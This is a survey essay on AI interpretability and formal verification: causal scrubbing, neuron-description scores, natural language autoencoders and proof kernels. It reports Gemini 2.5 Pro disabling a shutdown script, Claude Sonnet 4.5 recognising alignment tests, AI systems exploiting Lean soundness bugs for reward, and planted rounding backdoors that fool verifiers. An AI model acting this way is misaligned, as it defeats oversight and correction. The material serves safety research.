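One alternative used sampling to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant of each value before the threshold, then estimated the probability from these. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than cumulant propagation, so some of cumulant propagation's gain over plain sampling comes from calculating the cumulants more accurately than sampling can measure them.

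In these networks, a rare event is an unusually large value of a quantity whose distribution is close to Gaussian, so a few cumulants describe its extremes fairly well. If a model changes its behaviour only in 2032, that rare behaviour comes instead from specific weights, learned in training, that respond to a specific combination of facts. The interactions that matter could then involve many neurons at once, and an algorithm that drops all high-order cumulants would miss them. ARC suspects that an explanation could specify which high-order cumulants to track.

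## Readable explanations scored by automatic tests

ARC's estimators use explanations that nobody has to read. Many interpretability researchers would rather keep explanations readable and automate only the checking. Surprise accounting could in principle score these explanations, but the tests people have run on language models are simpler. They measure how well an explanation predicts or preserves what the network does.

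### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

In 2022, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a way to test a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute what. Such a hypothesis implies that certain changes to the network's activations should make no difference. A program makes those changes and measures how much worse the network performs.

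Redwood's example is a small model that receives three numbers. Its parts A, B and C feed into a final part, D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D outputs "true" if either check succeeds, and C and the third number don't matter.

If the hypothesis is right, A should give equivalent results on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because both start with a number above 3. The program can therefore replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second. It can give C a random input. It can also change the second and third numbers that A receives, since only the first should matter to A. If A responds to the third number, these replacements will scramble its output and the model will make more mistakes.

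The program works back from the output to the inputs and makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows in the same run. A score of 100% means the model performs as well as it did before the replacements, and 0% means it performs as badly as it would if the correct answers were shuffled. Redwood took the replacement values from other inputs rather than using zeros, because zeros can put a network into a state it never normally reaches.

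One test case was a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Redwood hypothesized that three attention heads provide the answer. Two "counting" heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. A "nesting" head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When the hypothesis also explained how the counting heads work, it recovered 88% of the model's performance. When it explained the nesting head instead, it recovered 84%, and when it explained both, 72%.

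The most detailed hypothesis got the lowest score because it allowed the most replacements. A high score may therefore mean only that a hypothesis is vague, which is why Gross objected to the test.

Redwood also tested the usual account of induction, in which a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account, for example by letting the model match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

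It is hard to say whether 86% is good. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". The explanations might be good enough for safety work, or too incomplete to help with it. The researcher suggested judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as finding inputs that fool the model. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project, said the low scores had led the team to abandon interpretability research. Another commenter reported that an earlier explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under the test.

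### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

Redwood listed several ways a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can pass the test. If every text about Paris in a dataset is also in French, the test can't distinguish a Paris detector from a French detector. It also can't check a hypothesis about a property that only one text in the dataset has, because there is no other text to take a replacement from.

A network may also contain a part that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule would mislead. On inputs where the rule works, this part only lowers performance, so a hypothesis that ignores this part can overstate how much of the performance the rule explains.

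The replacements can even make a network work better. Suppose two parts each add noise with a variance of 1, and the noise from both is always identical. Their combined noise has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis omits this link, the program draws a replacement for each part separately, and the variance falls to 2. The model may then make fewer mistakes, which gives the hypothesis a better score for omitting the link.

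Redwood proposed letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis omitted something important. Redwood compares this to ARC's heuristic arguments, which further arguments can overturn.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation of a network may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a program could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

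A network can compute XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". The researchers wanted to know whether standard tests would show which algorithm the network uses and which parts carry it out.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each one, they searched for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

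They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, with a total of 159 matches to different sets of neurons or ranges of activations.

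As the width of the hidden layers grew from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

These counts come from toy networks, and nobody can make a complete list for a large one. The researchers did train a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Published circuits in language models also leave room for alternatives. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) examined six of them and found that two worked almost as well with 20% of their connections removed.

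Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control behaviour could use any explanation that works for that purpose, and so could ARC's estimators. It matters more to someone who wants to know what will happen outside the tested cases, because two explanations can match on all four XOR inputs but imply different effects from altering a particular neuron.

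Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments. The researchers suggest checking an explanation against several criteria, or requiring it to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out. The second idea comes from causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues developed as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

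### Predicting a neuron from its description

Causal scrubbing is a fixed procedure whose steps anyone can inspect, whereas a test OpenAI introduced in 2023 relies on a language model. GPT-4 received passages of text along with a neuron's activations on them, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then simulated the neuron, using only the description and a passage to predict how strongly it would fire on each token. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

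OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presents GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

The score favours descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test uses 100 words of text in which "stop" appears ten times, and the unit fires on eight of them, four after "don't" and four after "won't". The description "fires on 'stop'" predicts two firings that don't happen, but its correlation with the real activations is about 0.88. The description "fires on 'stop' after 'don't'" predicts no false firings but misses half the real ones, and it scores only 0.69.

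The score also depends on which passages the test uses. If 1,000 words of ordinary text contained ten "stops", and only one followed "don't" or "won't", the broad description would score about 0.31. OpenAI warned that a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text because it describes a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it.

By 2024 researchers had extended the approach from neurons to the features in learned dictionaries, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses further problems with the scores. Unlike with a fixed test, a low score may mean either that the description is bad or that the simulator, itself a model that nobody fully understands, used it badly.

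### Language models that read activations

Newer methods train a language model to put activations directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic has used to audit its own models. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, a long list of numbers from a middle or late layer, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the original numbers from this text alone.

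Training rewards the verbalizer for close reconstructions and adjusts the reconstructor to make them closer. Nobody has to label activations. The score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. It is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation, and 1 if its reconstructions are always exact. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text while the score went up. Anthropic prevented this by first training both parts on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. To look for hidden codes, the researchers shuffled the finished explanations, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems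 to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The explanations also have some connection to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the explanation of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two activations. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time.

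The explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the text never mentions. On average, deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

### What a good reconstruction shows

A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a false sentence can do this too, so identifying an activation is different from describing it truly. A similar system by the researcher Chalnev illustrates the difference. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.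 Linear probes, simple classifiers that work directly on the activation's numbers, were still better at sorting the same activations into categories.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common the false statements are. They examined the four versions that Anthropic released for open models, using another language model to compare each statement with the text that produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the statements were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other names, starting with Kristopher Ellis.

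The explanations were still useful enough that a language model given only the explanation could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Even a wrong name may indicate to the reconstructor that the text is about somebody's real name.

The 76% to 93% figure comes from a language model judge that checked statements against the text, not against the activation. A correct statement about something the model under study had inferred would therefore count as unsupported.

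When Lek and colleagues trained new versions on three open models, false statements and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers count false statements.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time, for example by replacing a name, and reran the reconstructor. On one of the released versions, the change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the same kind of test often missed information that Dingeto knew was present. But paraphrasing barely affected the score and hiding the content words ruined it, which also suggests that the score depends on the gist of the text and hardly at all on its details.

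Dingeto also built toy models in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the explanations contained false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored the coded words but still used the true ones. Training the two parts together can therefore produce a code that a human reader would take literally.

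A language model that reads activations also brings its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With one Llama model, the better method answered 64% correctly. The same model also answered 64% correctly from the original text alone. With a second model, the text alone did better, 68% to 61%. In another experiment, the model reading the activations had knowledge that the model under study lacked, and used it to make up answers. A correct answer may therefore reveal nothing about the model under study.

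### Repairs for learned readers

Lek and colleagues changed the reward because the standard one can give no credit for true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each a distance of 1 from the centre. Without an explanation, guessing any one of these four points gives an average squared error of 2. The explanation "it is horizontal" rules out half the options. But a guess of "right" is then correct half the time and has a squared error of 4 the other half, so the average is still 2 and the explanation earns nothing.

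In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the explanation "it is horizontal" shows which one it was and earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while false statements grew more slowly. The researchers acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording.

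Dingeto's main repair is to train the model under study with extra linear classifiers that push it to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. A person or program can then check the verbalizer's statements against a probe. Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Given one true and one false statement about the chosen content, a new probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% when the model was trained without the extra classifiers.

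The advantage was larger when an adversary edited the explanations to include false statements while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe still ranked the statements correctly 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. But a newly trained verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. The repair also covers only facts picked before training. In these experiments, those facts were whether the text contained particular words from a list of at most 512.

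## The case that people must understand the mechanism

Many researchers think that safety depends on people understanding how a network works, even though language models that put activations into words make many false statements and a checker that calculates directly from the weights doesn't need words. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the first to try to explain networks systematically. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, have also made this case. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to aim for complete understanding but now wants only enough to help decide whether a model is safe.

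People who hold this view argue mostly against judging a model by its behaviour alone, because a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. An algorithm that estimates behaviour from the weights might detect such a model. But four of their concerns also apply to ARC's approach. If nobody understands the mechanism, people may overlook dangers they didn't think to ask about, and they gain no new concepts for asking better questions. They can measure a fault without finding its cause, fixing it or learning anything for the next model. And nobody can challenge the algorithm's verdict or take responsibility for it.

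### Dangers that nobody thought to ask about

In *Interpretability* (2021), Olah divides the safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown ones. Developers can anticipate known problems or see them in the model's behaviour, so they can test for them and train them away, but nobody tests for unknown ones. Programmers have the same difficulty with ordinary software, where testing catches the faults they expect. For the rest, they rely on careful design and on reviewing each other's code, which works because they can read it. Olah compares a network's weights to the low-level instructions of a complex program, and he wants researchers to translate them back into algorithms that an auditor could review in the same way.

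One of his examples is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Work on bias in machine learning tended to focus on a few categories such as race and gender, but researchers who examined CLIP's neurons also found neurons related to age, religion, mental health, disability, pregnancy and parental status.

If those researchers had instead used a perfect estimator to measure how much CLIP's outputs depend on gender, they would have gotten the right number but learned nothing about pregnancy. The estimate of catastrophe in ARC's plan has the same limit, because it covers only the outputs that the catastrophe detector flags.

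Olah's most ambitious hope, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), is to justify claims such as "a model will never lie". A complete list of the model's features might do this where an average over inputs can't, because someone could go through the list and consider everything the model can represent. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

Relying on people to understand the mechanism assumes that they can understand every feature, and Olah admits that this assumption "is doing a lot of work". They would also have to recognize dangers, including those that come from combinations of harmless features. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. At one minute per feature, 30 million features would take one person 250 working years, and a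 billion would take more than 8,000.

Olah hopes that features are organized in a way that spares people from reading them one at a time. In image-recognition networks, for example, many early neurons detect the same shape at different angles, and treating them as one family can make that part of the network up to 50 times simpler to study. He also imagines that researchers might one day find that 0.1% of a language model handles all its social reasoning. Auditors would then know where to look for attempts to mislead people.

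### Concepts for asking new questions

Before an algorithm can check whether a model is deceiving its users, someone has to define deception precisely. Olah suggests two definitions. Under the weaker one, the model internally represents a statement as false and makes it anyway. Under the stronger one, it also represents another participant in the conversation and aims to persuade them of the falsehood. A model writing a liar's lines in a novel might meet only the weaker definition. To choose between such definitions, or to think of a better one, people need some idea of what goes on inside the model.

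Researchers got the concept of induction, the copying behaviour on which Redwood tried causal scrubbing, by looking inside networks. They found that the attention heads responsible for it can cause a visible bump in a model's error curve during training. Olah thinks these heads probably also explain a lump in a well-known graph of how language models improve with more computation. The researchers who drew that graph had noted only that the lump marked the change from one-layer to two-layer networks. An estimator could have predicted the height of the curve at every point without giving anyone the idea of induction.

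Amodei notes that AI models have become better at predicting DNA and protein data, but that people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions and so gain no biological insight. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people might discover new facts about the world by studying how models represent it.

People can learn a model's concepts only if those concepts have a reasonably short description. Some of a network's structure may have no more pattern that a person can see than a table of random numbers, and no amount of studying it would give them a new idea. For safety, it also matters whether the questions people can already ask cover all the dangers.

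### Finding the cause of a fault

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the failure rate alone would have misled people. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through. The model had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This behavior looks like self-preservation.

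The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown, and sometimes it put the problems first. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. An estimator could have measured how often the model disabled the shutdown script, but the number would have been the same whether the cause was confusion or a wish to survive, which need very different remedies.

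Amodei worries about models that hide their reasons, and he wants something like a medical scan to examine them. A doctor diagnoses a disease with an MRI, prescribes a drug, and uses another MRI to see whether it is working. Developers would similarly examine a model, retrain it, and examine it again. He also thinks that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), whereas now they can discover each one only by trying it.

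What people learn from one model may also help them understand the next. Olah reports that many features recur across image-recognition networks. He suggests that auditors could compare a new model with its predecessor and review only the differences, as programmers do with a new version of their code.

Understanding the mechanisms in one model saves work on others only if models have a lot in common. Olah and his colleagues compared the alternative to a biology in which every species has completely different cells. Researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Finding a faulty part is also of limited use if nobody can change it without disturbing the rest of the model.

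### Answering for the verdict

Some decisions have to come with reasons. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain their mortgage decisions, so they cannot use models that nobody can explain. An applicant who is refused a mortgage wants to know which facts counted against them, and a proof that the model is right 95% of the time would not tell them that.

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger proposes that evaluators test how well a developer understands what kind of model its training produced and why, with a stricter standard for more capable models. He would keep behavioural tests but doubts they can show that a capable model isn't deceptive. Developers who prevent deception from arising may avoid having to detect it in a model that is trying to hide it.

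The obstacle is that nobody knows how to prove they understand a model. Hubinger rejects causal scrubbing for much the same reason as Gross, since the explanation "the whole model matters" would pass. He also thinks that asking developers to predict the model's behaviour doesn't work, because they could predict it well without understanding it, by training a similar model and watching what that model does. Accurate predictions on cases that evaluators can test may not carry over to the case they care about, such as a model that turns against its developers when it gets the chance.

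In the discussion below his proposal, Hubinger added two possible tests. A developer might have to remove an unwanted behaviour only by deleting training data, which would show that it knew what the model had learned from which data. Or developers might have to explain exactly why every past failure happened. He thinks the second test could be strict enough if AI progress is slow, but at some point there might be a failure that nobody can recover from.

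Olah sees a related problem in relying on other AI systems to do the explaining. He compares it to the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map and which computers proved in a way that people can't follow. He admits that his objection is partly aesthetic. His main concern is that if one AI system audits another, someone has to decide whether to trust the auditor, and many ways around this would make the audit likely to fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. He would accept AI assistance if people still verified the important parts.

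Human understanding makes a verdict accountable only if the reasons people give are the real ones. A developer could sincerely defend a model with a clear but false account of how it works, and evidence on learned readers suggests that such accounts are easy to produce. People can also challenge some verdicts without understanding the network, for example by objecting to the claim, the choice of inputs or the design of the checker.

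### The whole network, or enough for a decision

In 2021, Olah described three standards for fully understanding a network. Someone could have a theory of what every neuron does and show, layer by layer, that the weights produce each neuron's behaviour from the neurons before it. They could have a theory that explains every weight. For example, in one image-recognition network, a wheel detector feeds a car detector, and the weights between them should be positive only at the bottom of the picture, where cars have their wheels. Or they could write the weights by hand, without looking at the original, and get the same network. Olah reported that researchers had roughly met all three standards for one group of curve detectors, but not for any non-trivial network as a whole. In the network that came closest, they had explained about 30% of the neurons.

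Nanda once shared this goal. In 2025 his team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach and that the field's useful results had come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". They give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become better at recognizing them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Understanding that one representation was enough to show that the test result was wrong.

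Nanda told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he wants to use interpretability to do "model biology" on worrying behaviour and find out whether people should be concerned. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, describes the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. If interpretability always misses the same 10% of concepts, watching the model for longer won't reveal a danger that depends on them.

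Amodei is somewhere in between. He wants a scan that can find a wide range of problems, but he says that this is not "an all-or-nothing matter" and that every advance helps. He finds it unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work.

People who want only what matters for a decision avoid an impossible amount of reading, but they have to know in advance what matters, so they are more likely than Olah to miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Nanda's team still recommends sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features from a large dictionary, for finding things nobody was looking for. One reader of the team's proposal objected that tying research to specific goals would prevent the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said beforehand what their theories would be good for.

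### Partial human understanding against full algorithmic understanding

The Alignment Research Center doubts that people can ever fully understand a large network. If they can't, the choice is between "partial, human understanding" and "full, algorithmic understanding".

If people understand only part of a model, the part nobody has explained could still contain something dangerous. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asks whether people would need to understand 90% of a model, 99% or 99.99% to be sure that it contains no mechanism for deception. One reader suggested running only the 99.9% that people understood, which would remove anything hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that this might work under a much stricter definition of understanding than researchers now use. Current descriptions can leave out information that the exact activations carry, and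 many parts that make sense separately may do something unexpected together.

ARC's estimator is supposed to account for what a human reader would miss. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of estimating the chance that "something would look horribly wrong" if he investigated an incident. That chance should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even by a method nobody has thought of. This handles unforeseen mechanisms well, but it covers unforeseen kinds of harm only if the investigators would see that something was wrong.

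Christiano also argues that developers could repair a model without finding out why it would misbehave. Ordinary training can't distinguish between two models that behave identically on the training data, even if one of them would misbehave on other inputs. An estimate of how each would behave on those inputs could tell them apart, and developers could train the model to lower its estimated misbehavior. They would run the same procedure on the next model. When a reader asked why the model wouldn't learn to fool the estimator instead, Christiano said that ARC would judge its methods on the assumption that a model was trying to do this.

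But Christiano concedes most of the point about concepts. When a reader asked what ARC's explanation of a chess-playing network would look like, he said that it should predict how often the network wins from a given position, and that the prediction should be lower in games where the network isn't trying. However, "the word 'trying' will never appear" in the results. Someone who already had a precise question whose answer was the rules of chess might get them from the explanation, but it could not teach a person the rules.

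ARC's work is less useful to anyone who wants reasons. Hubinger doesn't mind what method developers use, so they could perhaps include ARC's estimates in their evidence, but they would still be unable to explain why training produced their model. Hubinger also wants worst-case guarantees that don't depend on a particular set of inputs. ARC's estimates are averages over a distribution, though its plan includes a search for the distribution on which the model does worst.

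Christiano doesn't think ARC's approach should replace human understanding in general. He says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now believes it should make up the large majority of work on alignment, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. He sees ARC as a backup in case the usual methods fail.

No one has a full algorithmic understanding of a trained network to compare with the partial understanding people have. Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that doing so for AlgZoo, its collection of tiny trained models, would be a huge milestone. One AlgZoo model has only 432 parameters. He doesn't think any existing approach to mechanistic interpretability can explain these models either.

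## What a checked proof about a network guarantees

Olah worried about who would vouch for an AI system that audits another. With a formal proof, a small conventional program can do the auditing. People still have to trust other things, including the wording of the theorem and the computer that runs the network.

### How a small program checks a proof that nobody reads

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs. Most of the code in a proof assistant helps people or AI systems find proofs. None of that code has to be reliable, because a small component called the kernel checks that every step of the finished proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

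This lets people use proofs that are too long to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker on it and declared "full confidence" a day after the announcement.

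The same approach works for software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system. Its core has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, roughly 240 per line of code. The project took 102 days. The researchers didn't inspect the proofs, which they count as a benefit of using agents.

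The best argument for unread explanations is that someone who read all 1.6 million lines would be more likely than the kernel to miss a gap. The argument applies only to proofs, not to ARC's estimates or to scores for readable descriptions.

No kernel checked any of the compact proofs about the largest-number transformer either. Gross told Filan that his team wrote C, the program that computes the guaranteed accuracy, in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. He thinks they could have done both C and the handwritten argument in a proof assistant. But no program checked that the code matches the argument, so anyone who relies on the 95.3% guarantee has to trust the argument, the code, the software that runs the code, and the processor.

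### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Because every statement follows logically from a contradiction, one such bug is enough to prove anything, including that a model never lies.

Lean's developers repaired several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026:

- On 22 July they fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit it only with a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect Comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source.
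- On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' timeline. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after his report.
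- On 14 September they released fixes for three more soundness bugs, which AI systems had found by deliberately attacking the kernel.

Comparator offered no protection against the second bug. Separate implementations of the kernel are meant to catch such cases. One of them, nanoda, did not have this bug, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar had combined it with a different bug in nanoda so that a single false proof could get past both kernels. Lean's documentation also describes another case, in which nanoda accepted the same false proof as the original kernel. The developers believe a third implementation would have rejected it.

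These bugs cast little doubt on proofs that people wrote in good faith, because nobody is likely to prove a false theorem by hitting one accidentally. They matter more if a proof comes from an AI system trained with a reward for every proof the kernel accepts. Exploiting a bug would earn the same reward as a real proof, and AI systems are already good at finding these bugs. Gross wanted proofs partly because they are hard to fake, but they stay hard to fake only if people fix the kernel's bugs faster than AI systems can find new ones.

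### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration that used Lean, points out that Lean can't protect against a false statement by a user or an AI tool.

Some of these mistakes come from conventions of the language. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, and 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes programs that search formal statements for such traps, and for statements that are true only because they apply to nothing. A theorem about a network could have both problems. Suppose someone defines the error rate as errors divided by inputs, but a mistake leaves the set of inputs empty. The error rate is then 0/0, which is 0 in Lean, so the kernel will accept a proof that the network never makes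 an error.

A theorem can also depend on claims that nobody has proved, because Lean lets users add their own axioms and leave proofs unfinished. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalizes part of a major result in quantum complexity theory. During that project, an automated tracker found an unfinished proof. The researchers then added a check that lists every axiom a main theorem depends on, and they made the unproved claim an explicit assumption of the theorem. The axiom check can't detect such assumptions, so other checks and people reading the mathematics have to find them. A change to the project once loosened the axiom check itself, and an audit found this fourteen minutes later.

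The Lean user Rute (2025) proposed a tool for checking proofs from untrusted provers. One party writes the theorem in advance, an AI system supplies the proof, and the tool confirms that the proof establishes that exact theorem. People then have to read only the theorem statement. In one release of formalized mathematics, this meant reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

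It can still be hard to judge whether a short statement is the right one to prove. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says the proof passed checkers that members of the community had built themselves. But mathematicians were still arguing about whether it answers the original question.

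The theorem about the largest-number transformer is easy to judge because anyone can see which number in a list is the largest. Claims about harm or deception are much harder to state as theorems.

### Real numbers and the numbers a computer uses

The theorem also has to describe the network that actually runs. Most proofs, including the compact ones, ignore the rounding that a computer does. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so

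2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right. In the 64-bit format it comes out as 1. The order matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

Gross and colleagues set out what their proofs would need to deal with rounding. C returns a number b, but it calculates b with rounding, so they would need a bound ε on the difference from the exact result. They would also need a bound ε′ on the difference between the accuracy of the exact model and that of the model as the computer runs it. The guarantee for the real program would then be

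accuracy ≥ b − ε − ε′

They think existing methods could find both bounds.

Other researchers have studied how rounding affects neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove narrower claims. A typical claim is that no small change to a particular picture, such as making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, will change the network's answer. A few verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, but users of the others have to trust the whole verifier.

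Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In one scenario they describe, a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source, and an attacker alters the network so that the verifier wrongly approves it. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits rounding errors in the optimization software that some verifiers use.

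A verifier's conclusion can also hold for a network computed with exact numbers but fail when the network runs on a real computer. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. The results of these sums depend on the computer, and on some computers they make the network give wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

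They tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 pictures. A set-up passed only if it detected the problem every time.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Set-ups that failed |
|---|---|
| Precision of the numbers | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |
| Rounding errors in the verifier (Zombori and colleagues' network) | 3 of 8 |

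The hardest version adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again. The result is 512 if the computer adds the ones first, but 0 if it starts with the huge number, because the ones are lost to rounding. None of the eight combinations of software, hardware and settings that Szász and colleagues tried triggered wrong answers in this version, so its risk is still hypothetical. Every other version triggered wrong answers on at least one real configuration.

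These backdoors were planted, and rounding would rarely do so much damage in a network that nobody had tampered with. But a safety guarantee is supposed to cover a network that might contain a backdoor. An AI system that wrote or trained another network could plant one as easily as a person could.

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round its numbers. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier would have to assume a lot about the computer that runs the network, ideally including the exact precision and order of every operation, but they offer no such verifier. Jia and Rinard suggest either modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or avoiding these issues by using quantized networks, whose weights and activations take only a limited set of values.

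### Verifiers that approve false claims

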